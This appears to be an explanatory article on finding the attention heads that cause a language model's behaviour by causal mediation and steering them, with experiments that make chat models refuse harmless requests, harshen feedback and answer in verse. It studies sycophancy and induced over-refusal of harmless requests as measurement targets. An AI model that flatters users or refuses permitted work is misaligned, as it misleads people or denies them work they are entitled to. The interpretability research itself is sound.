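# Finding the attention heads that cause a language model's behaviour, and whether steering them transfers

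## Attention heads, causal mediation and steering

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It contains hundreds or thousands of components called attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier in the text to the position the model is currently processing. Steering a model through its heads means altering the outputs of a few of them while the model writes, without retraining it. Researchers have used this to make models refuse requests, flatter users less and answer in verse.

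The work has two stages, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls localising and steering. Localising finds the parts of a model that cause a behaviour, and steering intervenes on them. A further question is whether steering still works on prompts other than those used to develop it. This requires some background on how heads fit into a model, how to score a whole response, and what it means for one part of a network to cause something.

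### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. If $x^{l}$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, the layer performs two additions, one from its attention heads and one from a feed-forward network:

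$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

(Like most papers on the subject, the formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) So the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

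The feed-forward network handles each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and the heads in a layer do this in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the residual streams there. The head's query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, while its value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

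Call the weighted average $z_i$ for head $i$. It is a short vector, often 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream can run to tens of thousands. The usual description of a transformer joins the short vectors of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the result by a single output matrix $W^O$. But one can cut that matrix into $H$ slices, one per head, and the same calculation becomes a sum:

$$\text{Attn} = [z_1; z_2; \dots; z_H]\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i W_i^O$$

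In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this identity to describe heads as "independent and additive". This property makes it possible to steer single heads, because adding a vector $\delta$ to $z_i$ changes the layer's output by exactly $\delta W_i^O$ and leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged.

A head's output is added to the residual stream, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to the stream, so a change in one head can grow, fade or cause changes in later heads. Later components sometimes compensate for the change, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists among the known difficulties of this kind of analysis. The formula gives what a head adds to the stream, but finding out how that affects the text requires running the rest of the model.

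### The probability of a whole response

Measuring a difference in the text is easy when the answer is one word, because the model gives a probability for that word. A refusal can run to several paragraphs, and no single word makes a poem a poem. Still, a model does assign a probability to any complete response. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These products become absurdly small (200 tokens at one half each give about $6 \times 10^{-61}$), so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$ of $T$ tokens:

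$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30. The response's log-probability is the sum of these, about −4.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01.

A researcher can compute the probability a model assigns to a response even if the model did not write it. For example, the researcher can give the model a prompt that asks for prose, append a poem as the response, and read off the probability of each token of the poem. Summing the logs of these probabilities and subtracting the same sum for a prose response measures how strongly the model favours verse over prose on that prompt. Longer responses score lower simply because they have more tokens. The score also depends on the exact wording, so a model about to refuse in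 other words may assign a low probability to the refusal being scored. But the method requires no human judge, and the result responds to small changes inside the model.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is the study of how much of an effect goes through a mediator, which is something on a path between cause and outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches in some patients. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, and the aim is to find how much of the patients' recovery comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin it leads them to take.

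Write $Y(x, z)$ for a patient's outcome under treatment $x$ and aspirin dose $z$. Let $x = 1$ mean treated and $x = 0$ untreated, and let $Z(x)$ be the dose the patient would take in each case. Pearl's definitions, averaged over patients, are then:

- **Total effect:** $Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$. Give the drug and let everything follow.
- **Direct effect:** $Y(1, Z(0)) - Y(0, Z(0))$. Give the drug, but hold aspirin at the dose the patient would have taken without it.
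- **Indirect effect:** $Y(0, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$. Withhold the drug, but give the aspirin the patient would have taken with it.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because measuring it means holding aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug doesn't work without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when treated. Similarly, two heads in a neural network that matter only in combination can both look useless when a researcher tests them one at a time.

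The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from epidemiology. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that randomising who gets an exposure is not enough to separate its direct effect from the part that passes through an intermediate variable. They formally defined what they called the pure direct effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted this definition and renamed it the natural direct effect. The definitions have always been hard to apply in practice because they combine what happens with treatment and what happens without it. For example, nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, because that would require treating the patient and then returning them to their original state.

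A neural network is easy to rerun, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought the method to language models with gender bias as the test case. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

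For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of two continuations, one fitting the nurse and one fitting the farmer. The intervention was to change "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Combinations of heads were only a modest concern in this case, since the summed effects of single heads came within about 11 per cent of the effect of changing every head at once. These results are encouraging for efforts to find a small set of responsible heads, though a choice between two short continuations is much easier to trace to particular heads than a page of flattery.

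Vig and colleagues replaced each head's attention weights, which control where it copies from. Later steering research mostly replaces the output vector $z_i$, which also carries what the head copied. Both methods keep the original prompt, replace one head's weights or output with those from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour between the two prompts this reproduces. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from short continuations to whole responses.

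### Why a probe does not find causes

Looking for relevant heads with linear probes takes less compute. A researcher collects a head's outputs on many texts that show a behaviour and many that do not, then trains a linear classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on texts it has not seen, the head's output contains information about the behaviour. The researcher can then rank all the heads in a model by the accuracy of their probes.

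A probe's accuracy cannot establish that the model uses the information. For example, a head might copy the word "love" from "I love this haiku" to the end of the prompt. A probe on that head would predict flattering feedback very well, but if no later layer uses what the head wrote, changing the head's output would not change the flattery. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two further reasons for caution: the probe may have picked up something that tends to accompany the behaviour, and a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

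Experiments have found mismatches between what probes can decode from a model's activations and what affects its output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the final layer where probes recovered the count accurately but swapping the activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer at places where probes recovered little. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features a probe weighted most and those the model's output was most sensitive to.

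Probes can still find causal directions, but their accuracy doesn't show that they have. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes could decode a quantity even when intervening along their directions failed. Regularised probes mostly passed the same test if the researchers chose the amount of regularisation by how well interventions worked. Patching is also limited, because it shows that a component matters but not what information the component carries.

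### Steering vectors

Once there is a place to push, steering needs something to push with. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations, or put in their place, while it generates text. In the additive version the activation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$, the steering factor, sets the strength. The most common recipe for $v$ is the difference in means. Take $N$ original prompts and $N$ contrasting ones, for instance requests for prose and the same requests for verse, record head $i$'s output on each, and subtract the averages:

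$$v_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_i^{\text{contrast},\,n} \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_i^{\text{orig},\,n}$$

Whatever the two sets of prompts share cancels out, leaving the average difference between them, so the quality of the vector depends on the prompts. If every harmful request is about explosives and every harmless one is about gardening, the vector will capture the difference between those topics as well as whatever leads to refusal.

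Papers that report a "difference in means" also differ in which token positions they average over. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues build a separate vector for each prompt position and apply it at that position. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) averages over all response tokens and adds the resulting vector at every response token.

### Where to steer and how to steer

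Where to steer and which vector to use are separate decisions. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that the residual stream is the most common place to steer, but that a change there can disturb many later computations at once. Attention heads are a narrower and less common target. *LocUS* (2026) describes two earlier ways of choosing them. One trains a probe on every head and keeps the heads with the most accurate probes. The other picks the most influential layer and keeps the heads whose outputs align best with the steering vector. Causal mediation is a third way, and choosing heads at random can serve as a control. Global steering steers every head, so it requires no selection.

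Mixing up the two decisions makes results hard to interpret. If steering fails, the heads may be wrong, the vector may be bad, or the steering factor may be too small. A fair test of a selection method therefore keeps the method of building the vector fixed and changes only the heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do this by pairing every selection method with each of three steering methods. If steering succeeds, it shows that steering the chosen heads can change the behaviour, but another set might work equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about claims to have found "the" mechanism behind a behaviour.

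### Three meanings of transfer

Papers on steering often report that an intervention "generalises" or "transfers", and the word covers at least three different claims.

The weakest form of transfer is to new prompts for the same behaviour. Researchers choose heads and build vectors on one set of prompts (held-in), then test them on prompts from another dataset (held-out). For refusal, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used pairs such as instructions to plant a bomb and instructions to plant a flower, then tested whether the same intervention made models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions.

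Transfer across forms is a stricter test, because the intervention has to work on a different version of the behaviour. Sycophancy, for example, can mean praising a poem because its author is fond of it, or agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. An intervention built on the first might well fail on the second, even if it handled new poems perfectly. The sycophancy test in the same paper measures transfer across forms, although the paper groups it with the refusal test under held-out data.

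The strongest claim is transfer across behaviours, where something found for one behaviour works for a different one. Izawa and colleagues report that the same few heads score highly for several personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. The location transfers in this case, but each persona still has its own steering vector. A claim of transfer can concern the heads, the vector or both, and evidence for shared heads is not evidence for a shared vector.

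## Measuring a head's effect on a whole response

Most earlier attempts to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour scored one or a few output tokens. For longer text, researchers often used a stand-in such as the phrase "As an AI", which tends to mark a refusal. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that such stand-ins can capture narrow behaviours but not flattery or verse.

A person or a second language model could read every output instead, but testing each of 1,600 heads on 50 prompts would require 80,000 readings. Most would be uninformative, because changing one head rarely turns prose into verse, and a reader who can only answer "verse" or "prose" will miss a small push towards verse.

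Generative causal mediation needs no reader because it uses the model's own probabilities for two complete responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2025) first presented the method at an ICML workshop as contrastive causal mediation, in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*. Their longer paper of February 2026 introduced the current name. An April revision dropped the word "Surgical" from its title, which is now *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*.

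### Building the pairs

The method starts from 50 contrastive pairs for each behaviour. The two prompts in a pair differ at one token:

| Behaviour | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Responses (original / contrasting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Instructions to plant a flower. | Instructions to plant a bomb. | help / refusal |
| Sycophancy | A haiku, then "I love this haiku. Critique it for me." | The same haiku, then "I hate this haiku. Critique it for me." | praise / criticism |
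| Verse | "Respond in prose", then "What is truth?" | "Respond in verse", then "What is truth?" | prose / verse |

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote the refusal pairs by hand, changing a different word in each. For sycophancy, they took haiku from a poetry website and put each one into the same template, so the two prompts in a pair differ only in whether they say "love" or "hate". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions for the verse pairs.

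The model under study generates the responses itself by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same response. Responses run to about 128 tokens, and a second model checks that the behaviour is present in one response of each pair and absent from the other. The response to the contrasting prompt serves as the example of what the original prompt should produce after steering, so nobody has to write an example refusal or poem. Each model has its own set of examples, in its own wording.

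The haiku pairs are a slightly odd way to study sycophancy, since criticising a poem because the user hates it is just as deferential as praising one because the user loves it. The two prompts differ in the user's opinion, so the method finds heads through which that opinion changes the feedback. Steering towards the contrasting response makes the feedback harsher, but the model may still be taking the user's opinion into account.

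### Patching one head and scoring two responses

For one pair and one head $Z$, activation patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the head's output at every position.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the head's output at each position with the saved one. Everything later in the network recomputes from there.
3. With the replacement in place, append the contrasting response and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Do the same for the original response.
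4. Subtract the original response's total from the contrasting response's total.

In symbols, with $p$ for prompts, $r$ for responses, $z$ for the head's output and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to a whole response:

$$\text{IE}(Z) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}})}{\pi_\theta(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}})}$$

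The log of a ratio is the difference between the two logs, so this is the subtraction in step 4. The arrow means that this head's output is replaced with what it would have been if the prompt had asked for verse. Every other head still starts from the prompt that asks for prose. A high score means that the replacement moves the model towards the poem and away from the prose. Averaging over the 50 pairs gives each head one score, and head selection keeps the top few per cent of heads.

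Strictly speaking, this formula is not an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because it never subtracts the outcome without the intervention. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, subtract the score of the unpatched model, and so does *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026). For generative causal mediation the missing baseline would be

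$$S_0 = \log \pi_\theta(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi_\theta(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}})$$

This expression does not contain $Z$, so for a given pair it has the same value for every head. Leaving out the baseline therefore shifts every head's score by the same amount, which does not change the ranking, even after averaging over pairs.

Leaving the baseline in does make the scores hard to interpret. They will usually be negative, even for helpful heads, because the model strongly prefers its own response to the original prompt. Leaving it in would also make a ranking by absolute size unreliable, so we must subtract the baseline before ranking that way. Kramár and colleagues rank components by absolute size because they want to know how much a component matters, regardless of direction.

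### A worked example

In this invented example, the contrasting response has a log-probability of −210 and the original response has one of −95, given the original prompt with nothing patched. A researcher then patches three heads, one at a time.

| | Contrasting response | Original response | Score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | −210 | −95 | −115 | |
| Head A patched | −188 | −101 | −87 | +28 |
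| Head B patched | −209 | −96 | −113 | +2 |
| Head C patched | −206 | −80 | −126 | −11 |

The ranking is A, B, C, whether one goes by the score or by the change from baseline. (By absolute size the raw scores would put C first and A last.)

Patching head A raises the log-probability of the contrasting response by 22 and lowers that of the original by 6, for a total of 28. Patching head B has almost no effect. Head C ranks last, even though patching it raises the contrasting response's log-probability by 4, which multiplies its probability by about 55. The original response's log-probability rises by 15, a factor of more than three million, so the original becomes more likely relative to the contrasting response. A head could have this effect by strengthening the model's focus on the topic the two responses share. Scoring only the contrasting response would have ranked head C above head B,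 by 4 to 1, which is why the score also subtracts the change in the original response.

With head A patched, the original response is still ahead by 87, so the model would go on writing prose. The score ranks heads, but patching the top-ranked head alone may not change the text.

Expressing head A's effect as a share of the whole also requires the total effect of changing the prompt. If the two log-probabilities on the contrasting prompt are −90 and −200, the score is +110 and the total effect is 110 − (−115) = 225. Head A then accounts for 28/225, or about 12 per cent. The shares for all the heads need not add up to 100 per cent, because heads interact. Generative causal mediation skips this step because it uses only the ranking of the heads.

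Heads A, B and C roughly match the three categories in Nam and colleagues (2025). *Causal Head Gating* sorts heads into facilitating, irrelevant and interfering, but uses a different method. It learns a gate for each head, which can be set anywhere between off and on, and measures how the setting affects performance on a task. This works on any ordinary dataset and requires no matched prompts, but without a contrasting prompt it can't show what the head would have written if the user had asked for verse.

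### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every head. Attribution patching estimates the results for all the heads together, using slopes.

Fix one pair, and let $f(z)$ be the score as a function of the head's output, with the original prompt and everything else held constant:

$$f(z) = \log \pi_\theta(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z) - \log \pi_\theta(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z)$$

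Then $f(z_{\text{orig}})$ is the unpatched baseline and $f(z_{\text{contrast}})$ is the score after patching. A first-order Taylor expansion around $z_{\text{orig}}$ treats $f$ as a straight line near that point:

$$f(z_{\text{contrast}}) \approx f(z_{\text{orig}}) + \nabla_z f(z_{\text{orig}}) \cdot (z_{\text{contrast}} - z_{\text{orig}})$$

Moving the baseline to the left-hand side gives the estimate:

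$$f(z_{\text{contrast}}) - f(z_{\text{orig}}) \approx \nabla_z f(z_{\text{orig}}) \cdot (z_{\text{contrast}} - z_{\text{orig}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_z f$ lists how fast the score rises as each number in the head's output increases. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, computes it for every head in one backward pass. Attribution patching multiplies each entry of the gradient by how far patching would move the corresponding number, then adds up the products. The result approximates the change from the baseline score, not the raw score, because the baseline has been subtracted.

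Suppose head A's output has only two numbers. They are 1.0 and −0.5 on the original prompt and 3.0 and 0.5 on the contrasting one, so the differences are 2 and 1. If the slopes are 10 and 5, the estimate is 10 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 25, which is close to the true change of 28.

The February 2026 version of the paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, as $z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{contrast}}$. Head A would then score −25 instead of +25, and keeping the highest scores would select the heads that most strongly suppress the behaviour. This is almost certainly a misprint. The expansion gives contrasting minus original, and both Kramár and colleagues and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) print the equivalent. In the February experiments, heads chosen by attribution patching also steered about as well as heads chosen by activation patching, which would be hard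 to explain if the ranking had been reversed. Anyone implementing the method from the printed formula would need to flip its sign.

### What each method costs

This example uses a model with 1,600 heads (40 layers of 40) and the usual 50 pairs. Scoring the two responses counts as one forward pass, since the hardware can process them in parallel.

Activation patching needs one forward pass per pair to record the heads' outputs on the contrasting prompt, then one for every head on every pair. With 50 pairs and 1,600 heads, that is 50 + 1,600 × 50 = 80,050 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 100 forward and 50 backward. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, activation patching takes roughly 400 times as much compute as attribution patching. The gap grows with the number of components. *Circuit Stability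 Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the compute for activation patching scales with the number of prompts times the number of components, while the compute for attribution patching scales only with the number of prompts.

For attention heads, 80,050 passes is a lot but feasible, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran both methods. The exact method is impractical for smaller components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single 1,024-token prompt, and each would need its own pass.

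### How wrong the estimate can be

The straight-line approximation fails when the score curves between $z_{\text{orig}}$ and $z_{\text{contrast}}$. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the resulting error in *When Attribution Patching Lies* by comparing estimates with exact patching. For the five components of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with the largest true effects, the average error was about 20 per cent of the range of true effects on two tasks (picking the right name to finish a sentence, and comparing numbers) and 53 per cent on recalling facts.

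In GPT-2 small, activation patching ranked one head in layer 4 seventh out of 144. Attribution patching, which only estimates the effect, underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher keeping the top 5 per cent, or seven heads, would therefore include this head with activation patching but miss it with attribution patching.

Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component on its own, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They correct for this by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. This requires one more backward pass per head. When they split the change into five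 smaller steps and corrected each one, the error on the Llama name task fell from 19.8 to 3.5 per cent. The same method barely helped with factual recall, where the error fell from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent.

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. When an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, a small nudge barely changes it, so the slope is near zero, even though the full change from one prompt to the other might change the weight a lot. This mostly affects estimates for queries and keys. Generative causal mediation patches head outputs, so saturation affects it only through the attention of later heads.

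The other source of error is cancellation. Part of a head's effect goes straight to the model's output and part goes through later layers, and these parts can have opposite signs. If their true values are +10 and −8, the head's effect is +2. An estimate that gets the −8 wrong by a fifth, as −9.6, gives a total of +0.4, which makes the head look only a fifth as important as it is.

They advise using the estimate as a filter, then checking the top candidates by activation patching. With 1,600 heads and 50 pairs, checking the top 160 would take 8,000 passes, a tenth of the number needed to check every head. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimate's error for a given component tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so they use exact measurements on a few prompts to correct the estimates for the rest. For attention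 heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79 per cent. But they project that the correction would need a few thousand prompts to save more computation than it uses, so it is of little use with 50 pairs.

All of these error figures come from tasks that score a single next token. A sum over 128 tokens could be more accurate if the errors at different tokens partly cancel, or less accurate if they all have the same sign. The most relevant evidence is indirect. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates and exact effects correlate strongly except in the first and last layers, and they found little difference in how well the selected heads steer.

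### Knockouts

The third variant sets the head's output to zero instead of replacing it with the value from the contrasting prompt:

$$\text{IE}_0(Z) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z \leftarrow 0)}{\pi_\theta(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z \leftarrow 0)}$$

This avoids the 50 runs that record head outputs on the contrasting prompts, but it needs one pass per head per pair, so it takes about as much compute as activation patching. Computing the score still requires the contrasting response.

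Knocking out a head measures the effect of everything the head writes on the original prompt, while patching measures only the effect of the part that would differ under the contrasting prompt. Either method can show a larger effect than the other.

If a head writes the same vector whatever the prompt, patching it has exactly zero effect, because the replacement is identical to the original. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes this point about any activation that has the same value for every input. Later layers may still need that vector to produce ordinary English, so knocking the head out could badly damage both the prose and the verse response. If it damages the prose more, the head will look like a good place to steer towards verse.

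A head may write almost nothing when the prompt is about flowers but a strong signal when it is about bombs. Zeroing its output on the flower prompt removes almost nothing, so its knockout score stays near the baseline. Patching in its output from the bomb prompt, however, could push the model strongly towards refusal. Someone who wants to induce refusals would want to find this head, but a knockout on the flower prompt would not reveal it. A head gets a high knockout score when removing it favours the contrasting response, which means it was supporting the original response or suppressing the contrasting one.

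The head may also never output zero on real text, in which case zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. These differences may explain why knockouts did no better than probes or random choice in the February 2026 experiments, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported in their 2025 abstract that all three of their variants consistently beat both.

### Assumptions behind the score

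Patching position by position only makes sense if the tokens in the two prompts line up. Swapping "flower" for "bomb" keeps them aligned as long as each word is a single token. If the tokeniser split one of those words in two, every later position would be off by one, and the patch would put the head's output for one word where another belongs. Zhang and Wang had a similar problem with Google's Gemma models, which split two-digit numbers that other models keep whole. The requirement also limits which behaviours the method can handle. It works for swapping "prose" for "verse", but the tokens of a plain request have no natural alignment with those of a three-paragraph attempt to talk the model out of refusing.

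In the refusal pairs, the two fixed reference responses differ in topic as well as in whether they refuse. One is about planting flowers, and the other declines to help plant a bomb. In the verse and haiku pairs, both responses are about the same question or the same poem. The difference in topic matters because refusals often name what they are refusing. When steering made one of the models decline to write a speech promoting peace, for example, its refusal mentioned promoting peace. A head that only copies the object of the request forward could therefore score well, because patching in "bomb" makes a refusal that mentions bombs more likely. Using a different word in each pair does not remove the problem, since a general-purpose copying head would copy whichever word was there. A control pair with two harmless objects, such as flowers and trees, would show how much of a head's score comes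 from the topic.

A pair with two 128-token responses will also tend to count for more in the average over 50 pairs than a pair with two 30-token responses, because its sums have more terms and can usually change by more. The same imbalance can arise within a pair if one response is a short refusal and the other is a long set of instructions. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response would even this out, but the published formula does not do so.

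Some tokens in a response probably also reveal more about a head's effect than others. By the tenth token of a reference refusal, the model's context already includes "I'm sorry, but", so the rest of the refusal is fairly predictable whether or not anyone has patched a head. Much of the signal for refusal may therefore be in the first few tokens, in which case a whole-response score gains little over the older single-token methods. Verse should be different, because the model could lapse into prose at each new line. Breaking the score down by token position would show whether this is true, and for which behaviours the longer response is worth the extra computation.

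### When heads cover for each other

Because the method patches one head at a time, it can miss heads that matter. The simplest case is knocking out a head that has a backup, meaning another head that does little until the first one stops working. Suppose the main head normally adds 20 points in favour of the original response, and a backup head in a later layer adds 18 when the main head is knocked out. Knocking out the main head then changes the score by only 2, and knocking out only the backup changes nothing, because it wasn't contributing. Knocking out both changes the score by 20.

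Patching in a value from the contrasting prompt can also miss redundant heads, depending on how later layers combine their outputs. Suppose five heads all copy the word "prose" to the end of the prompt, and later layers use whichever word most of the heads copied. Patching one head to write "verse" leaves four writing "prose", so the model still responds in prose. Each head therefore gets a low score, even though patching all five together would produce a poem. If one head writing "verse" were enough to switch the model to verse, each head would score highly when patched alone.

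Nam and colleagues found signs of both redundancy and interaction in Meta's Llama 3 models. Several different small sets of heads were each sufficient for the same task, and what a head did depended on which others were active. They studied syntax, common sense and mathematics, but there is no obvious reason to expect less redundancy or interaction in refusal or style.

Testing heads in pairs would catch the simplest cases, but 1,600 heads form about 1.28 million pairs, which would take 64 million passes with 50 prompt pairs. It would still miss the group of five. Kramár and colleagues use a check that takes less compute to look for important components that a ranking has missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and measure how much the score changes. If it hardly changes, large missed effects are unlikely. A big change means that the ranking missed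 either a single strong head or a group that works together.

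## Generative causal mediation tested on refusal, sycophancy and verse

Patching a single head rarely changes what a model writes, so a ranking of heads is useful only if steering the top few dozen together changes its output. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this on three chat models: Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-13B-DPO, and Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. All three came out in 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards.

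The researchers steered the models to refuse harmless requests, to criticise a haiku the user had just praised, and to answer in verse when told to respond in prose.

The researchers selected heads by activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts, linear probes or random choice. They steered 1 to 10 per cent of the heads in one-point steps, as well as 50 and 100 per cent, with ten steering factors from 1 to 10. Testing these 120 combinations across three models, three behaviours, five head selections and three steering methods gave 16,200 settings, and running 50 prompts in each produced 810,000 responses. Another language model judged the responses, and one counted as a success only if it got top marks for showing the behaviour, for relevance and for fluency.

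### Three ways to steer

All three steering methods change the output $z$ of each selected head at each position in the prompt. Mean steering discards the old output and substitutes a multiple of the head's average output on the contrasting prompts:

$$z \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar{z}_{\text{contrast}}$$

This also discards any information in the head's output about the particular question. Difference-in-means steering keeps the old output and adds the difference between the head's average outputs on the contrasting and original prompts, multiplied by a steering factor. A factor of 1 moves the head's average output on the original prompts to its average on the contrasting prompts. Larger factors move the output further than changing the prompt normally would. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 2 for prose prompts and 3 for verse prompts. If the number is 2.2 for a particular prose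 prompt, a factor of 1 raises it to 3.2 and a factor of 8 raises it to 10.2.

The third method requires training. *ReFT* (2024) proposed representation fine-tuning as an alternative to changing a model's weights. The weights stay frozen, and training produces a small edit to the model's activations:

$$z \leftarrow z + R^{\top}(Wz + b - Rz)$$

The matrix $R$ has only a few rows, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The product $Rz$ is a short list of numbers, $Wz + b$ is the list that should replace it, and multiplying the difference by $R^{\top}$ gives the change to add to $z$. Because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, multiplying the new $z$ by $R$ gives exactly $Wz + b$. The part of $z$ perpendicular to the rows of $R$ stays the same.

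For example, let $z = (2, 7)$ and let $R$ have a single row that selects the first number. If $W$ is zero and $b$ is 5, the new output is $(5, 7)$. Mean steering would have replaced both numbers. If $W$ is not zero, the new value can also depend on the head's original output.

ReFT grew out of patching, but it learns the replacement values instead of copying them from another prompt. If $Wz + b$ is replaced with $Rs$, where $s$ is the activation on another prompt, the formula patches only the part of the activation that $R$ picks out. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained ReFT to produce the contrasting response to the original prompt, so it learned from the desired text, while the other two methods use only the prompts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats a version with four rows as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

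Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their use of ReFT in two ways that don't quite match. In one, they extract a steering vector from the trained weights. In the other, they apply the whole formula to each head's output, so the change can differ from prompt to prompt. They also rescaled the ReFT vectors to a standard length. Rescaling helped ReFT but hurt the other two methods.

### Average success rates

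The last column below gives their overall averages. The other columns average the nine results they report for each steering method, one for each combination of model and behaviour.

| Head selection | Difference in means | Mean steering | ReFT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
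| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

These are averages over all 120 settings, including many that nobody would use, such as steering every head with a factor of 10. For refusal on Qwen with difference in means, heads chosen by activation patching averaged 0.46 but reached 0.90 at their best setting. A high average mostly means that a method works over a wide range of settings. The averages also include the settings that steer all heads, where the selection method can't affect the result.

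Patching beat probes by 0.14 with difference in means, but by only 0.02 with mean steering and 0.03 with ReFT, so about three quarters of its overall lead comes from difference in means.

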